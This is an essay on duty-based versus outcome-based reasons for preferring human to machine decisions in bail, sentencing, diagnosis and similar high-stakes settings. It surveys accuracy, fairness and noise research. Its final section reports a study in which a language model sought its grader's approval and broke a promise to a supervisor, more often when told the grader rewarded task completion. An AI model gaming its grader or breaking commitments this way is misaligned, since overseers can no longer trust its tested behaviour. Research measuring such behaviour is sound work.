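# Duty-Based and Outcome-Based Reasons for Preferring Human to Machine Judgment in High-Stakes Decisions

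## The question and the two kinds of reason

Courts, hospitals, employers, welfare offices and armies use computer systems to help make decisions about people, and some of these systems can decide without a human. Many people want a human to pass the sentence, choose the treatment or select the target, especially in a *high-stakes decision*, one that could deprive someone of life, liberty, health or livelihood. Some of their reasons are about results, either that a human will decide better or that switching to machines will do harm elsewhere. Other reasons are about what a decider owes the *decision-subject*, the person the decision is about. Anyone who accepts a reason of this second kind has grounds to want a human even when the machine makes fewer errors.

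A thought experiment about sentencing helps separate the two kinds of reason. A judge reads the file of a woman guilty of burglary, hears her lawyer and sends her to prison for three years, citing her earlier convictions and the value of what she stole. In a second version, a machine takes the judge's place. It receives the same file and plea, imposes the same sentence and prints the same grounds. The woman goes to the same prison and leaves on the same day. Does she have any complaint about the machine's sentence that she could not also make about the judge's?

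This is the *equal-output case*. Anyone who answers no wanted a human only for the sake of the verdicts and should accept the machine once its verdicts are as good, while anyone who answers yes must give a reason other than the verdict. The case must assume that the judge and the machine agree on every defendant, including the unusual ones, because agreement on a single sentence could be luck. They also make the same mistakes, so any complaint that the machine is biased or unreliable applies equally to the judge.

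The law professor Eugene Volokh would in principle let software replace judges if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human opinions do, because "what matters is the result, not the process". In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) replies that this debate has focused too much on outputs and too little on how a court arrives at them. He notes that people choosing a spouse have reason to make a good choice and also reason to make it themselves, even if a benevolent parent would choose better. The example refutes the claim that process never matters, but it gives less support to a defendant who objects to being judged by a machine, because she is not choosing anything. She would have to argue that the court owed her a certain kind of decider.

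Her two sentences still differ in two ways. The judge's reasons led to the three-year sentence, whereas the machine's printed reasons may have played no part in its calculation. Volokh asks only that an AI judge give reasons that support its decision. Also, if courts everywhere adopt the machine, fewer people will learn how to judge. That loss is an outcome, so matching the verdicts does not remove every outcome-based reason. A stricter version of the case removes them all by making everything the two decisions cause the same as well.

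### Results and duties

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of a choice depends only on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. Deontology is named from the Greek words for duty and study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes it as one of the theories about which choices morality requires, forbids or permits, and as opposed to consequentialism. The usual test case is one in which you can stop other people from murdering several innocents only by killing one innocent person yourself. As Piers Rawling explains in *Deontology*, a consequentialist may hold that you must do it, because killings of that kind are bad and fewer are better, while many deontologists hold that you must not.

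The disagreement takes the same form in court. A consequentialist asks which arrangement leads to better sentencing overall. A deontologist may think that the court owes this defendant something it may not trade for slightly better sentences for other people. People can use either theory's reasons without accepting the whole theory, and most people use both. An *outcome-based reason* to prefer a decider rests on the likely results of choosing that decider. A *duty-based reason* rests on what someone owes to someone else, regardless of the effect on results.

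The boundary depends on what counts as a result. If "a human being listened to her" counts as a good result, then every duty becomes an outcome and nobody can set up the strict equal-output case. "Results" therefore means the verdict and whatever the decision causes, not the manner of deciding. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins make a similar stipulation about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. They call an objection deontological if it would count against such weapons even when the weapons brought the best outcome, which they take to be victory in a just cause with the fewest casualties on all sides. They admit that this line is idiosyncratic, since some theorists regard sparing civilians as a duty in its own right rather than a goal.

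Two further pairs of terms describe how a reason works. A *pro tanto* reason (Latin for "to that extent") has some weight, but other reasons can outweigh it, while an *absolute* reason prevails over any opposing reason. A hearing has *instrumental* value if it helps the judge get the facts right, and *non-instrumental* value if it is worth having even when it changes nothing.

"Non-instrumental" and "duty-based" are different ideas, though legal writing can sometimes make them seem the same. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) discusses the old conviction that everyone should have a day in court whether or not it changes the judgment. Some of the writers Huq surveys base this conviction on autonomy or a citizen's responsibility. On another reading, the day in court matters because taking part makes people feel better. That feeling is an effect of the procedure, so an appeal to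 it is outcome-based, even though it has nothing to do with accuracy.

### Which decider the reasons favour

Deontological reasons need not be absolute. Rawling describes deontologists who accept only threshold constraints, which forbid an act only up to a certain point. Someone could likewise hold that the court owes the burglar a human judge, but that this duty would give way if human judges sent far more innocent people to prison than the machine did.

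A consequentialist, who cares only about results, could also prefer human judges. Tasioulas lists several worries about AI judges that concern only their effects. Litigants might learn to game the software by withholding information. Lawyers who no longer see humans decide real cases might lose the ability to criticise the machine's work, and certain styles of legal reasoning might crowd out others that are equally lawful.

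Duty-based reasons can also favour the machine. In the American asylum system, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent, although cases were assigned at random. Tasioulas takes these figures from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who think that such variation can sometimes violate rights. If an asylum office owes applicants like treatment for like cases, it has a duty-based reason to use an algorithm that gives identical cases identical answers. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend lethal robots on non-consequentialist grounds, noting that earlier defenders had all argued from consequences. They mainly ask whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly, and conclude that some would.

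### What counts as a machine decision

Human judgment goes into every automated system. Huq, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, points out that engineers choose the type of algorithm and, in a neural network, the number of layers and the connections between them. They also select the training data, which record people's past actions, including prejudiced ones. After launch, other people correct and maintain the system. European data-protection law gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", but read literally, that phrase describes no existing system. If any human contribution were enough, every system would already meet the demand for a human decision.

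Huq argues that a demand for a human decision makes sense only as a demand for human judgment after the system has encountered the person and classified her. It is "cold comfort" to the person now facing the software that an engineer once adjusted it. A *machine decision* is therefore one in which no human exercises judgment on the particular case after the system has produced its output. A judge who reads a risk score and then forms her own view makes a human decision, but if a clerk forwards the score unread, the decision is still the machine's.

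The same test applies to weapons. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Alex Leveringhaus (2022) describes an "out-of-the-loop" system as one that a human programs with a mission and that then applies force without an operator. In an "on-the-loop" system, an operator stands by with the power to override. Letting an attack proceed is a human decision only if the operator has considered the target, not merely watched the screen.

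Huq conceded that some systems already needed very little engineering by hand once in operation, and that the human share could keep shrinking. The definition would still apply, because it doesn't depend on anything before the output. But it also makes it hard to explain why a human stepping in late should matter if humans have shaped the system all along. Without an explanation, Huq warns, the demand is something like an aesthetic preference, and Huq finds no general justification for a legal right. An outcome-based explanation would be that a late check catches errors or prevents some other harm. A duty-based explanation has to show that the decision-subject has a claim on someone's attention at that moment that no designer could have met in advance.

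### How philosophers have drawn the contrast

Tasioulas's *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) divides the reasons under two headings, *functionality* and *inherent significance*. Functionality is a machine's ability to achieve a worthwhile goal reliably, without wasting resources or violating moral norms as it operates. Inherent significance is whatever depends only on the fact that a machine, and not a human, has the task. Tasioulas gives the example of an unemployed man who has applied for jobs for months or years without any human reading his applications. Even if the software is as effective, efficient and respectful of norms as the average recruiter, Tasioulas finds the man's situation worrying, but grants that the worry is hard to pin down and that a sceptic may see it as mere nostalgia. For graver cases, such as sentencing, Tasioulas suggests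 that something of value is lost when the decision is not made by someone who can take responsibility and understand the person's plight as a fellow human.

Functionality includes obedience to moral norms as well as results, so a recruiting program that invades applicants' privacy fails on functionality, even though the objection to it is duty-based. Inherent significance covers only the reasons that would remain against a machine that did everything properly.

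Tasioulas leaves open whether the human factor is one consideration among others or amounts to an obligation, and its weight seems to vary with the task. Tasioulas (2022) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that accuracy may be all that counts in cancer diagnosis, whereas using a robot judge would sacrifice something important even if its sentences were less biased than a human's. This is an appeal to intuition, but the earlier article contains a plausible explanation of it, which is that the concern is strongest where a decision evaluates a person's merit, desert or entitlements. Sentencing evaluates the defendant in this way, but a cancer diagnosis does not evaluate the patient.

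Writers on autonomous weapons use different terms, calling objections either contingent or in principle. A contingent objection depends on the present state of technology or politics. For example, enemies might hack the weapons, or sensors might mistake a farmer for a fighter in battle, but better engineering could eventually fix both problems. An objection in principle would apply even to a weapon without such faults. Leveringhaus therefore assumes for the sake of argument that the machine can tell combatants from civilians, though he doubts any machine will be able to. Without this assumption, the practical failure would settle the matter before anyone considered the principle.

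An objection of principle is not necessarily a strong one. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that a well-known objection of this kind, that machines cannot act for the right reasons, is unsound. Leveringhaus examines three arguments of principle and finds that none proves autonomous weapons morally repugnant. He opposes them because they are unpredictable, which is a contingent fault.

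The weapons vocabulary also only roughly matches the contrast between duties and results. Michael Robillard (2025) writes in *Does Terminator Have Rights?* that one of the most popular arguments of principle appeals to the *responsibility gap*, in which someone should answer for a harm but no one fairly can. Yet Skerker and colleagues observe that the gap would close if the weapon became a full moral agent, so even this objection depends on what machines are like. Conversely, some outcome-based objections would remain however much the engineering improved. For example, if people came to feel that the law was no longer their business once machines ran it, making the machines more accurate would not change that feeling.

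Officials often leave it unclear which sort of objection they have in mind. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, a paper for the Australian Academy of Law's *What's Wrong With AI Judges?* (2025), Justice Kristina Stern finds a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI cannot and should not replace judicial decisions, "at least for the present". That qualification makes sense if the objection is that machines are not yet good enough, but someone who thought that courts owe defendants a human judge would have less reason to add it.

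The table shows which of the main arguments for a human decider survive in each version of the equal-output case. An argument survives if it still applies to the case, though it may be a bad argument for other reasons.

| Argument for a human decider | Kind of reason | Survives if only the verdicts match? | Survives if all results match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide more accurately | Outcome-based | No | No |
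| Machines err less often, but their errors do more damage | Outcome-based | No | No |
| Reliance on machines erodes human skill or public trust | Outcome-based | Yes | No |
| Respect for a person's dignity requires a human decider | Duty-based | Yes | Yes |
| The decider must consider this person's own case and give the real reasons | Duty-based | Yes | Yes |
| Judge and judged should be people who could have been in each other's place (*role-reversibility*) | Duty-based | Yes | Yes |
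| The decider must act for moral reasons | Duty-based | Yes | Yes |
| Someone must be able to answer for a wrong decision | Duty-based | Yes, if the shared verdicts include mistakes | Yes, on the same condition |

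## Expected accuracy as a reason to choose the decider

Perhaps the most common reason for wanting a human judge or doctor is the belief that humans get more cases right. This belief can be tested, and where the evidence shows that machines get more cases right, the same reasoning favours the machine. The argument for the machine assumes that, other things being equal, a court or hospital should choose the decider whose mistakes will do less harm. On many tasks, especially predictions, that decider is now a machine, so the court or hospital should choose it unless some other reason outweighs the difference in harm.

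Fewer mistakes don't always mean less harm, because some mistakes are worse than others. *Expected loss* accounts for this by multiplying how often each kind of error occurs by how bad it is and adding up the results.

### A bail example

A judge who decides whether to jail a defendant before trial can make two mistakes. In a false detention, she jails someone who would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble. In a false release, she frees someone who then absconds or commits a crime. So:

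expected loss = (rate of false detentions × their cost) + (rate of false releases × their cost)

Suppose that a judge and a machine have the error rates below, which are shares of all the cases they decide.

| | False detentions | False releases | Loss if both errors are equally bad | Loss if a false release is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8% | 6% | 14 | 26 |
| Machine | 5% | 8% | 13 | 29 |

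If false releases and false detentions count equally, the machine does better, with an error total of 13 to the judge's 14. If a false release counts three times as much as a false detention, the judge does better, with a weighted total of 26 to the machine's 29. They tie when it counts one and a half times as much. Over a thousand cases, the machine needlessly jails 30 fewer people than the judge and wrongly frees 20 more. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to decide whether that exchange is worth making, because it depends on how bad it is for a harmless person to lose weeks of freedom, and perhaps a job, compared with what a wrongly released defendant does to other people.

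Risk-assessment software usually produces a probability, and officials choose the probability above which to detain. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant would abscond or offend, and suppose that a false release is *k* times as bad as a false detention. The expected loss is *p* × *k* from releasing the defendant and 1 − *p* from detaining, so detention is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50 per cent when the errors are equally bad and 25 per cent when a false release is three times as bad. Officials would still have to choose *k* themselves, but those who worry more about false releases could lower the machine's threshold instead of going back to the judge, and the machine might then make better decisions than she does.

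This difficulty does not arise if a machine makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other, because its expected loss is then lower than the human's, however serious each kind of error is.

### Formulas and experts

Psychologists were making this comparison long before modern AI. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts who weigh the facts of a case in their heads with formulas that combine the facts by a fixed rule, for instance to predict whether a parolee will reoffend. It reviewed about twenty studies and found almost none in which the experts clearly did better. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found the formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, experts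 did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent, and the two were about equally accurate in the rest.

Grove and colleagues also found that experts did worse relative to formulas when their information included an interview. One would expect the opposite if meeting people revealed things about them that a formula misses.

Meehl allowed for an exception. A formula may rightly predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, because he nearly always does, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Human judges benefit from this exception only if they can tell facts that justify overruling the formula from facts that only seem to, and the averages suggest that they often can't.

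### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past bail cases in New York City to predict missed court dates, using information that judges had at the bail hearing. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that in the simulation the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. Crime here mostly means missed court dates. The city could have the first reduction if it jailed as many people as before, or the second if it accepted as much crime as before. Either option reduces one problem without worsening the other, so nobody needs to settle how bad a false release is compared with a false detention.

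About 50,000 people spend time in the city's jails each year, and *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) estimates that this number could fall by about 20,000. On this account, the reduction is possible because judges rank defendants badly. They treat too many people facing felony charges as high risks and too many facing misdemeanour charges as low risks, and they give too little weight to prior record. The extra defendants jailed by strict judges also come from the whole range of predicted risk, rather than being the next most dangerous.

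These figures are limited because courts learn only how the defendants they released behaved. If the algorithm would free someone the judge jailed, the records can't show which was right. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that was not in the file, such as whether family had come to support the defendant or whether the defendant seemed to understand the order to return. Jailed defendants could therefore be riskier than released defendants whose files look the same.

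Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing judges who had similar caseloads but differed in leniency. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. The algorithm then selected the riskiest of these people for detention until the total share of defendants jailed matched that of a stricter judge. Those who remained free missed court dates less often than the people whom the stricter judges had released.

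This is good evidence that strict judges choose the wrong extra people to jail, but it can't show what would happen if a court freed people whom even lenient judges detain. For the larger estimates, the researchers used released defendants with similar records to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved, so the 41.9 per cent figure is less certain than the finding that judges misrank risk. The simulation also assumed that courts followed the algorithm, whereas judges who can overrule it could reintroduce errors.

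### Equal error rates across groups

Black and Hispanic defendants account for nearly 90 per cent of jail spells in New York, according to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, so they would gain most from a large fall in detention. But a group can gain overall and still bear a disproportionate share of the remaining errors.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used. Among people who did not reoffend, the software rated black defendants as higher risks nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because ProPublica and the company were measuring different things.

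Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it detains would have missed their court date, and 20 per cent of those it releases miss theirs. The court's decisions are therefore equally reliable for both groups. But 400 people in group A would miss court if released, compared with 300 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
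| Detained, would have missed court | 300 | 150 |
| Detained, would have appeared | 200 | 100 |
| Released, missed court | 100 | 150 |
| Released, appeared | 400 | 600 |
| Share of reliable defendants whom the court detains | 33% | 14% |
| Share of unreliable defendants whom the court releases | 25% | 50% |

A reliable person from group A is more than twice as likely to go to jail as a reliable person from group B. The court could narrow this gap by requiring a higher risk before detaining anyone from group A, but then it would treat people with the same risk differently because of their group.

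More careful programming can't remove the conflict. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived a formula that links the quantities. Let *b* be the share of a group who would miss court, *v* the share of detained people who would have missed it, and *m* the share of unreliable people whom the court releases. The share of reliable people whom it detains is then:

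*b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For group A, this is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or one third, as in the table. If two groups have the same *v* but different *b*, at least one of the two error rates must differ between them, unless the court makes no false detentions.

The formula applies to decisions whoever makes them. A judge who has never seen a risk score still detains some people and releases others, and her decisions would fit in the same table if we knew how each person would have behaved if released. Going back to human judges would therefore not remove the conflict. It may change which group bears more of the errors, in either direction, and it makes the pattern harder to see because judges don't write down probabilities. The records used to estimate *b* are also imperfect, and can reflect where police patrol as well as how people behave. This is a serious objection to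 many risk scores, but it gives little reason to prefer human judges, because they read the same records.

### Diagnosis

Researchers who compare doctors with machines can choose cases in which the right diagnosis eventually became clear, so they avoid the bail study's problem of missing outcomes. Microsoft published such a comparison in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 per cent. Park (2026), for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that there were 304 such cases and that physicians without reference materials got only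 22 per cent right. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

The physicians were at a disadvantage on the hard cases because hospitals normally refer such patients to specialists, and no specialists took part. The study is therefore weak evidence about replacing specialists, but better evidence about patients who see only a generalist. The gap on the emergency cases, which were more ordinary, is also evidence about those patients. Much of the gain came from the underlying language models and not from Microsoft's method of coordinating them, as the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported, so the system's accuracy should rise as the models improve.

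The diagnoses were made in a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the research did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The percentages also count every wrong diagnosis equally, whereas expected loss depends on which diagnoses were wrong. A system that missed a few treatable cancers could do more harm than a doctor who often confused two mild infections. However, the accuracy gaps are so large that the system's errors would have to be much worse than the physicians' to reverse the result.

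### Language models as judges

Courts can seldom check a verdict against anything like a patient's eventual diagnosis. Researchers can get around this by inventing cases in which they know what the law requires. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have twice tested language models this way.

In *Judge AI*, first posted in January 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Some judges received an earlier decision that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversing it. Some read about a remorseful defendant who had since worked for reconciliation, and others about one who had publicly mocked the tribunal. In the researchers' view,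 only the earlier decision was legally relevant.

GPT-4o followed the earlier decision regardless of the defendant's character. The judges were easier on the sympathetic defendant, and the earlier decision had no significant effect on their rulings. When the earlier decision supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only about 40 per cent of the judges did. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons for upholding the conviction but then reversed it, presumably by mistake, which GPT-4o never did in 100 runs.

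For its later experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case, which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had tested on 61 federal judges. A court valued the harm a woman suffered in a car accident at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, Nebraska law had no cap, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Some judges had to follow a *rule* to use the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to follow a *standard* to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived.

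By these criteria, GPT-5 was right in all 200 runs and the judges were right 52 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time, while two weaker models were right 50 per cent of the time. Because all 200 runs came from GPT-5, they show how consistently it answers, not how 200 different AI judges would decide. The human judges had 50 minutes and could not consult clerks or colleagues as they normally could.

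It is also unclear whether the judges were wrong nearly half the time. They applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the researchers' criteria called for it in 46 per cent, which suggests that some of them wanted a badly injured woman to have full compensation. Posner and Saran argue that the standard allowed judges to apply either state's law, so those who departed from the expected answer may have been using legitimate discretion. This defence doesn't cover the judges who were given the rule. When the rule required the cap and the plaintiff was the more sympathetic party, only about a third of them applied it. The group was very small, but the judges who didn't apply the cap either misread the case or put their own view of justice above the law.

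Whether the second possibility counts as an error depends on what judges are supposed to do. Legal *formalists* think judges should apply the law as it stands. Legal *realists* hold that judges do depart from the law for moral or practical reasons, and some think this is often good. A formalist would count GPT-5's perfect score as better judging, but a realist might count some of the judges' departures as successes. They would calculate different error rates from the same decisions, so expected loss can depend on a disputed value judgment even before anyone decides how bad each error is.

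Posner and Saran accept that there may be no objective standard for ranking GPT-4o against the judges. They still lean towards the judges, because 91 law students who took part in the war-crimes experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. They reason that GPT-4o must be the worse judge unless law students make better judges than professionals. This does not follow, because the students resembled the model only in how they responded to two features of one appeal. Professionals could be worse than students at setting sympathy aside and still be better judges overall, because they are better at running a trial or assessing a witness.

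### Noise and reasonable disagreement

One argument against human judges is that they disagree with each other. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same problem. They cite a study in which 208 judges recommended sentences for 16 invented cases. The judges unanimously recommended prison in only three cases. In another case, the average recommendation was 1.1 years in prison, but one judge proposed 15.

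Noise differs from bias, which is an error in the same direction on average. Suppose that the right sentence is three years, and that one judge always gives two years while another always gives four. Their average is exactly right, so there is no bias, but every defendant gets the wrong sentence. Statisticians express the point like this:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, which measures how far they spread around their average. In the example, noise is one year and accounts for the whole error. Sentencing one person to an extra year in prison does not make up for sentencing another to a year too few.

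Software that gives the same answer to the same case has no noise of this kind, but when it is wrong, it repeats the mistake everywhere. The bail study suggests that consistency is valuable. *Man and machine* reports that a model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges. One explanation is that the model learned what judges usually do without learning their inconsistencies. Language models are not always so consistent. Posner and Saran mention research by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models gave unstable answers to up to half of a set of legal disputes, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

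Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer, since they only need to see how much judges differ. But those differences are errors only if there is one right answer, and Tasioulas doubts that there always is. Some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale ranks every option, so several verdicts may be reasonable with none of them best. Tasioulas objects that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat bail as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, which leaves out how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the accused's dependants. One judge might release a single mother despite a real risk that she will not return, while another detains her, and both decisions may be reasonable.

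How well this reply works for bail decisions depends partly on the law. New York law required judges to consider only flight risk, and Posner and Saran suggest that the algorithm beat the judges there partly because many judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. But most states require judges to weigh several factors, and Tasioulas's objection is stronger in those states.

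Even then, the objection covers only some of the variation. It is hard to believe that 15 years and 1.1 years are equally reasonable sentences for the same crime. The objection also doesn't excuse a judge who is harsher when tired, because tiredness isn't a value the judge has weighed. Where two verdicts are equally reasonable, the defendant's freedom still depends on which judge happens to hear the case. Tasioulas recognises this drawback, and thinks neither a judge's freedom to choose nor the demand to treat like cases alike always takes priority.

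If several verdicts are equally good, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either a human or a machine decider. Posner wants a human to decide these cases. He told an audience in April 2026, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* A human's coin flip is no more accurate than a machine's, so his preference needs a reason other than accuracy.

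### Volokh's output test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposes the Modified John Henry Test, a way to compare human and machine judges without first agreeing on the right verdicts. A program competes with perhaps ten average human performers on perhaps ten tasks, and experts assess the work without knowing who or what produced it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It needn't match the best judges, because it would mostly replace ordinary ones, but a candidate for the Supreme Court would have to match the experienced appellate judges who usually get that job.

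Volokh defends persuasiveness as the criterion for judging legal opinions because a program that can write a persuasive brief for either side could write one for each possible result and choose the most persuasive. If the experts find its argument convincing, they have in effect concluded that its result is correct. Volokh proposes a different test for findings of fact and considers hacking a more serious obstacle than the lack of human reasoning.

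The proposal has the merit of holding machines to a standard that lawyers already apply to each other. It also allows for reasonable disagreement, since experts can find a verdict persuasive without thinking it the only possible one. But persuasive writing can support a bad decision, and experts might overlook what influenced it. In the war-crimes experiment, sympathy affected how the judges voted, but none of them mentioned it in their reasons, so a panel reading their opinions one at a time could not have noticed the effect. Spamann and Klöhn found it by changing the defendant's character while keeping the legal issue the same. An output test for AI judges would likewise need to compare verdicts across matched cases.

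An average score over ten tasks also does not reflect how much harm each mistake does. A program could pass with nine superb opinions and a tenth that sends an innocent person to prison. A human judge who wrote ten duller opinions and made only trivial mistakes would have a lower expected loss.

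## Outcome-based reasons for human judgment when the machine is more accurate on average

Someone who cares only about results can accept that a machine makes fewer mistakes than a judge and still prefer the judge. An average error rate describes only the cases that researchers happened to test, and it doesn't show whether the mistakes occur together or what happens to a court system that stops relying on judges. These gaps allow four arguments for human judgment, which concern unusual cases, shared mistakes, the reliability of tests and the effects on institutions.

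### Broken legs

Meehl's example of the cinema-goer with a broken leg shows how a formula that is usually right can miss a decisive fact. Broken legs are too rare to be among the formula's fixed inputs. Sometimes the record itself is false. Huq repeats a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an Arkansas woman lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody discovered the error until one conscientious person looked into it.

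Stories like this are about people who were right to intervene, but whether intervention helps overall also depends on how often people overrule sound decisions. Suppose that a formula decides 1,000 bail cases. Ten contain a broken leg, a fact that makes the formula's answer wrong, and the formula is right in 80 per cent of the others. A judge who can overrule the formula notices nine of the ten broken legs, but she also thinks she sees one in 5 per cent of the ordinary cases, or about 50. The formula was right in about 40 of those, so she introduces a mistake in each, and she corrects the other ten by luck. In total, she corrects 19 mistakes and makes 40. If she wrongly saw broken legs in only 1 per cent of the ordinary cases, she would correct 11 mistakes and make eight, so her interventions would reduce the total number of mistakes.

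Most real judges seem closer to the first version. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and often overruled it. The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look worse. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have at preventing missed court dates and new arrests, and nearly 70 per cent did worse than if they had chosen at random.

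The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts that it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than the other judges to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

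The broken-leg argument therefore supports discretion for some judges, if a court can identify them. It is also weaker against newer systems, because a language model that reads the whole file can take account of a broken leg if anyone has recorded it. The judge then has an advantage only in facts that nobody has written down.

### Mistakes that occur together

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, all the cases share an unusual feature, such as an earlier conviction in a foreign court. A different judge hears each case and has a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. Together the judges make about 50 mistakes. A machine that reasons the same way every time gets either all 1,000 cases right or all of them wrong. If it has a 3 per cent chance of misjudging this type of case, it makes 30 mistakes on average, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

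| | Separate judges | One machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 50 | 30 |
| Likely number in practice | Between 30 and 70 | None (97% chance) or 1,000 (3% chance) |
| Average harm if it grows in proportion to the mistakes | 50 | 30 |
| Average harm if it grows with the square of the mistakes | About 2,550 | 30,000 |

If every mistake adds the same amount of harm, the machine does less harm on average than the judges. If harm grows with the square of the number of mistakes, the machine does almost twelve times as much. The judges still do less harm on average when harm grows more slowly than that, as long as doubling the number of mistakes multiplies the harm by more than about 2.25.

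Harm could grow this fast for practical reasons. Appeal courts and defence lawyers may be able to correct 50 wrongful detentions, but not 1,000 that arrive together. Harm also grows faster when the same people suffer the mistakes repeatedly. Computer scientists use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for a situation in which many organisations rely on one system, or on systems with common components or training data. Suppose that five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all switch to the same model, which wrongly refuses 8 per cent, each lender makes fewer mistakes than before, but eight good applicants in every 100 can't borrow from any of the five.

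A pointless hiring criterion, such as a dislike of one college, does limited damage at a single firm, because other firms will judge the applicant differently. If a whole industry uses it, a rejected applicant may have to find another occupation. The same would be true if the shared criterion were sensible, so the main problem is the scale of the exclusion rather than its arbitrariness. A firm's interest in efficient screening may justify turning her away once, but it is a poor justification for closing an entire industry to her. Fairness tests that compare racial groups can miss this problem, since a model can treat the groups equally and still reject the same individuals at every firm.

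But judges' mistakes aren't independent either. New York's bail judges tended to overrate the risk from defendants facing felony charges, and a shared prejudice can affect many courtrooms just as shared software can. A machine's repeated mistake may even be easier to deal with, because an auditor can find the pattern and one correction fixes it for everyone, whereas judges' separate mistakes each need their own appeal. The argument favours variety among decision-makers, but a court could also get that by using several models, built in different ways from different data to make their mistakes less alike.

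### Whether test results carry over

All these calculations assume that we know how often the machine errs. Hospitals and courts have to learn this from tests, and a system can pass a test for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. One program seemed to recognise pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions this example and then investigates a fault that is harder to detect, in which a language model learns to seek its grader's approval.

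Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, often another program, scores the model's answers, and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. A model that aims for high scores will behave exactly like one that does what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. They then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

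An early version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. In a version from late in the same training run, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. A court that tested the late version only with documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty would have seen it keep the promise 91 per cent of the time.

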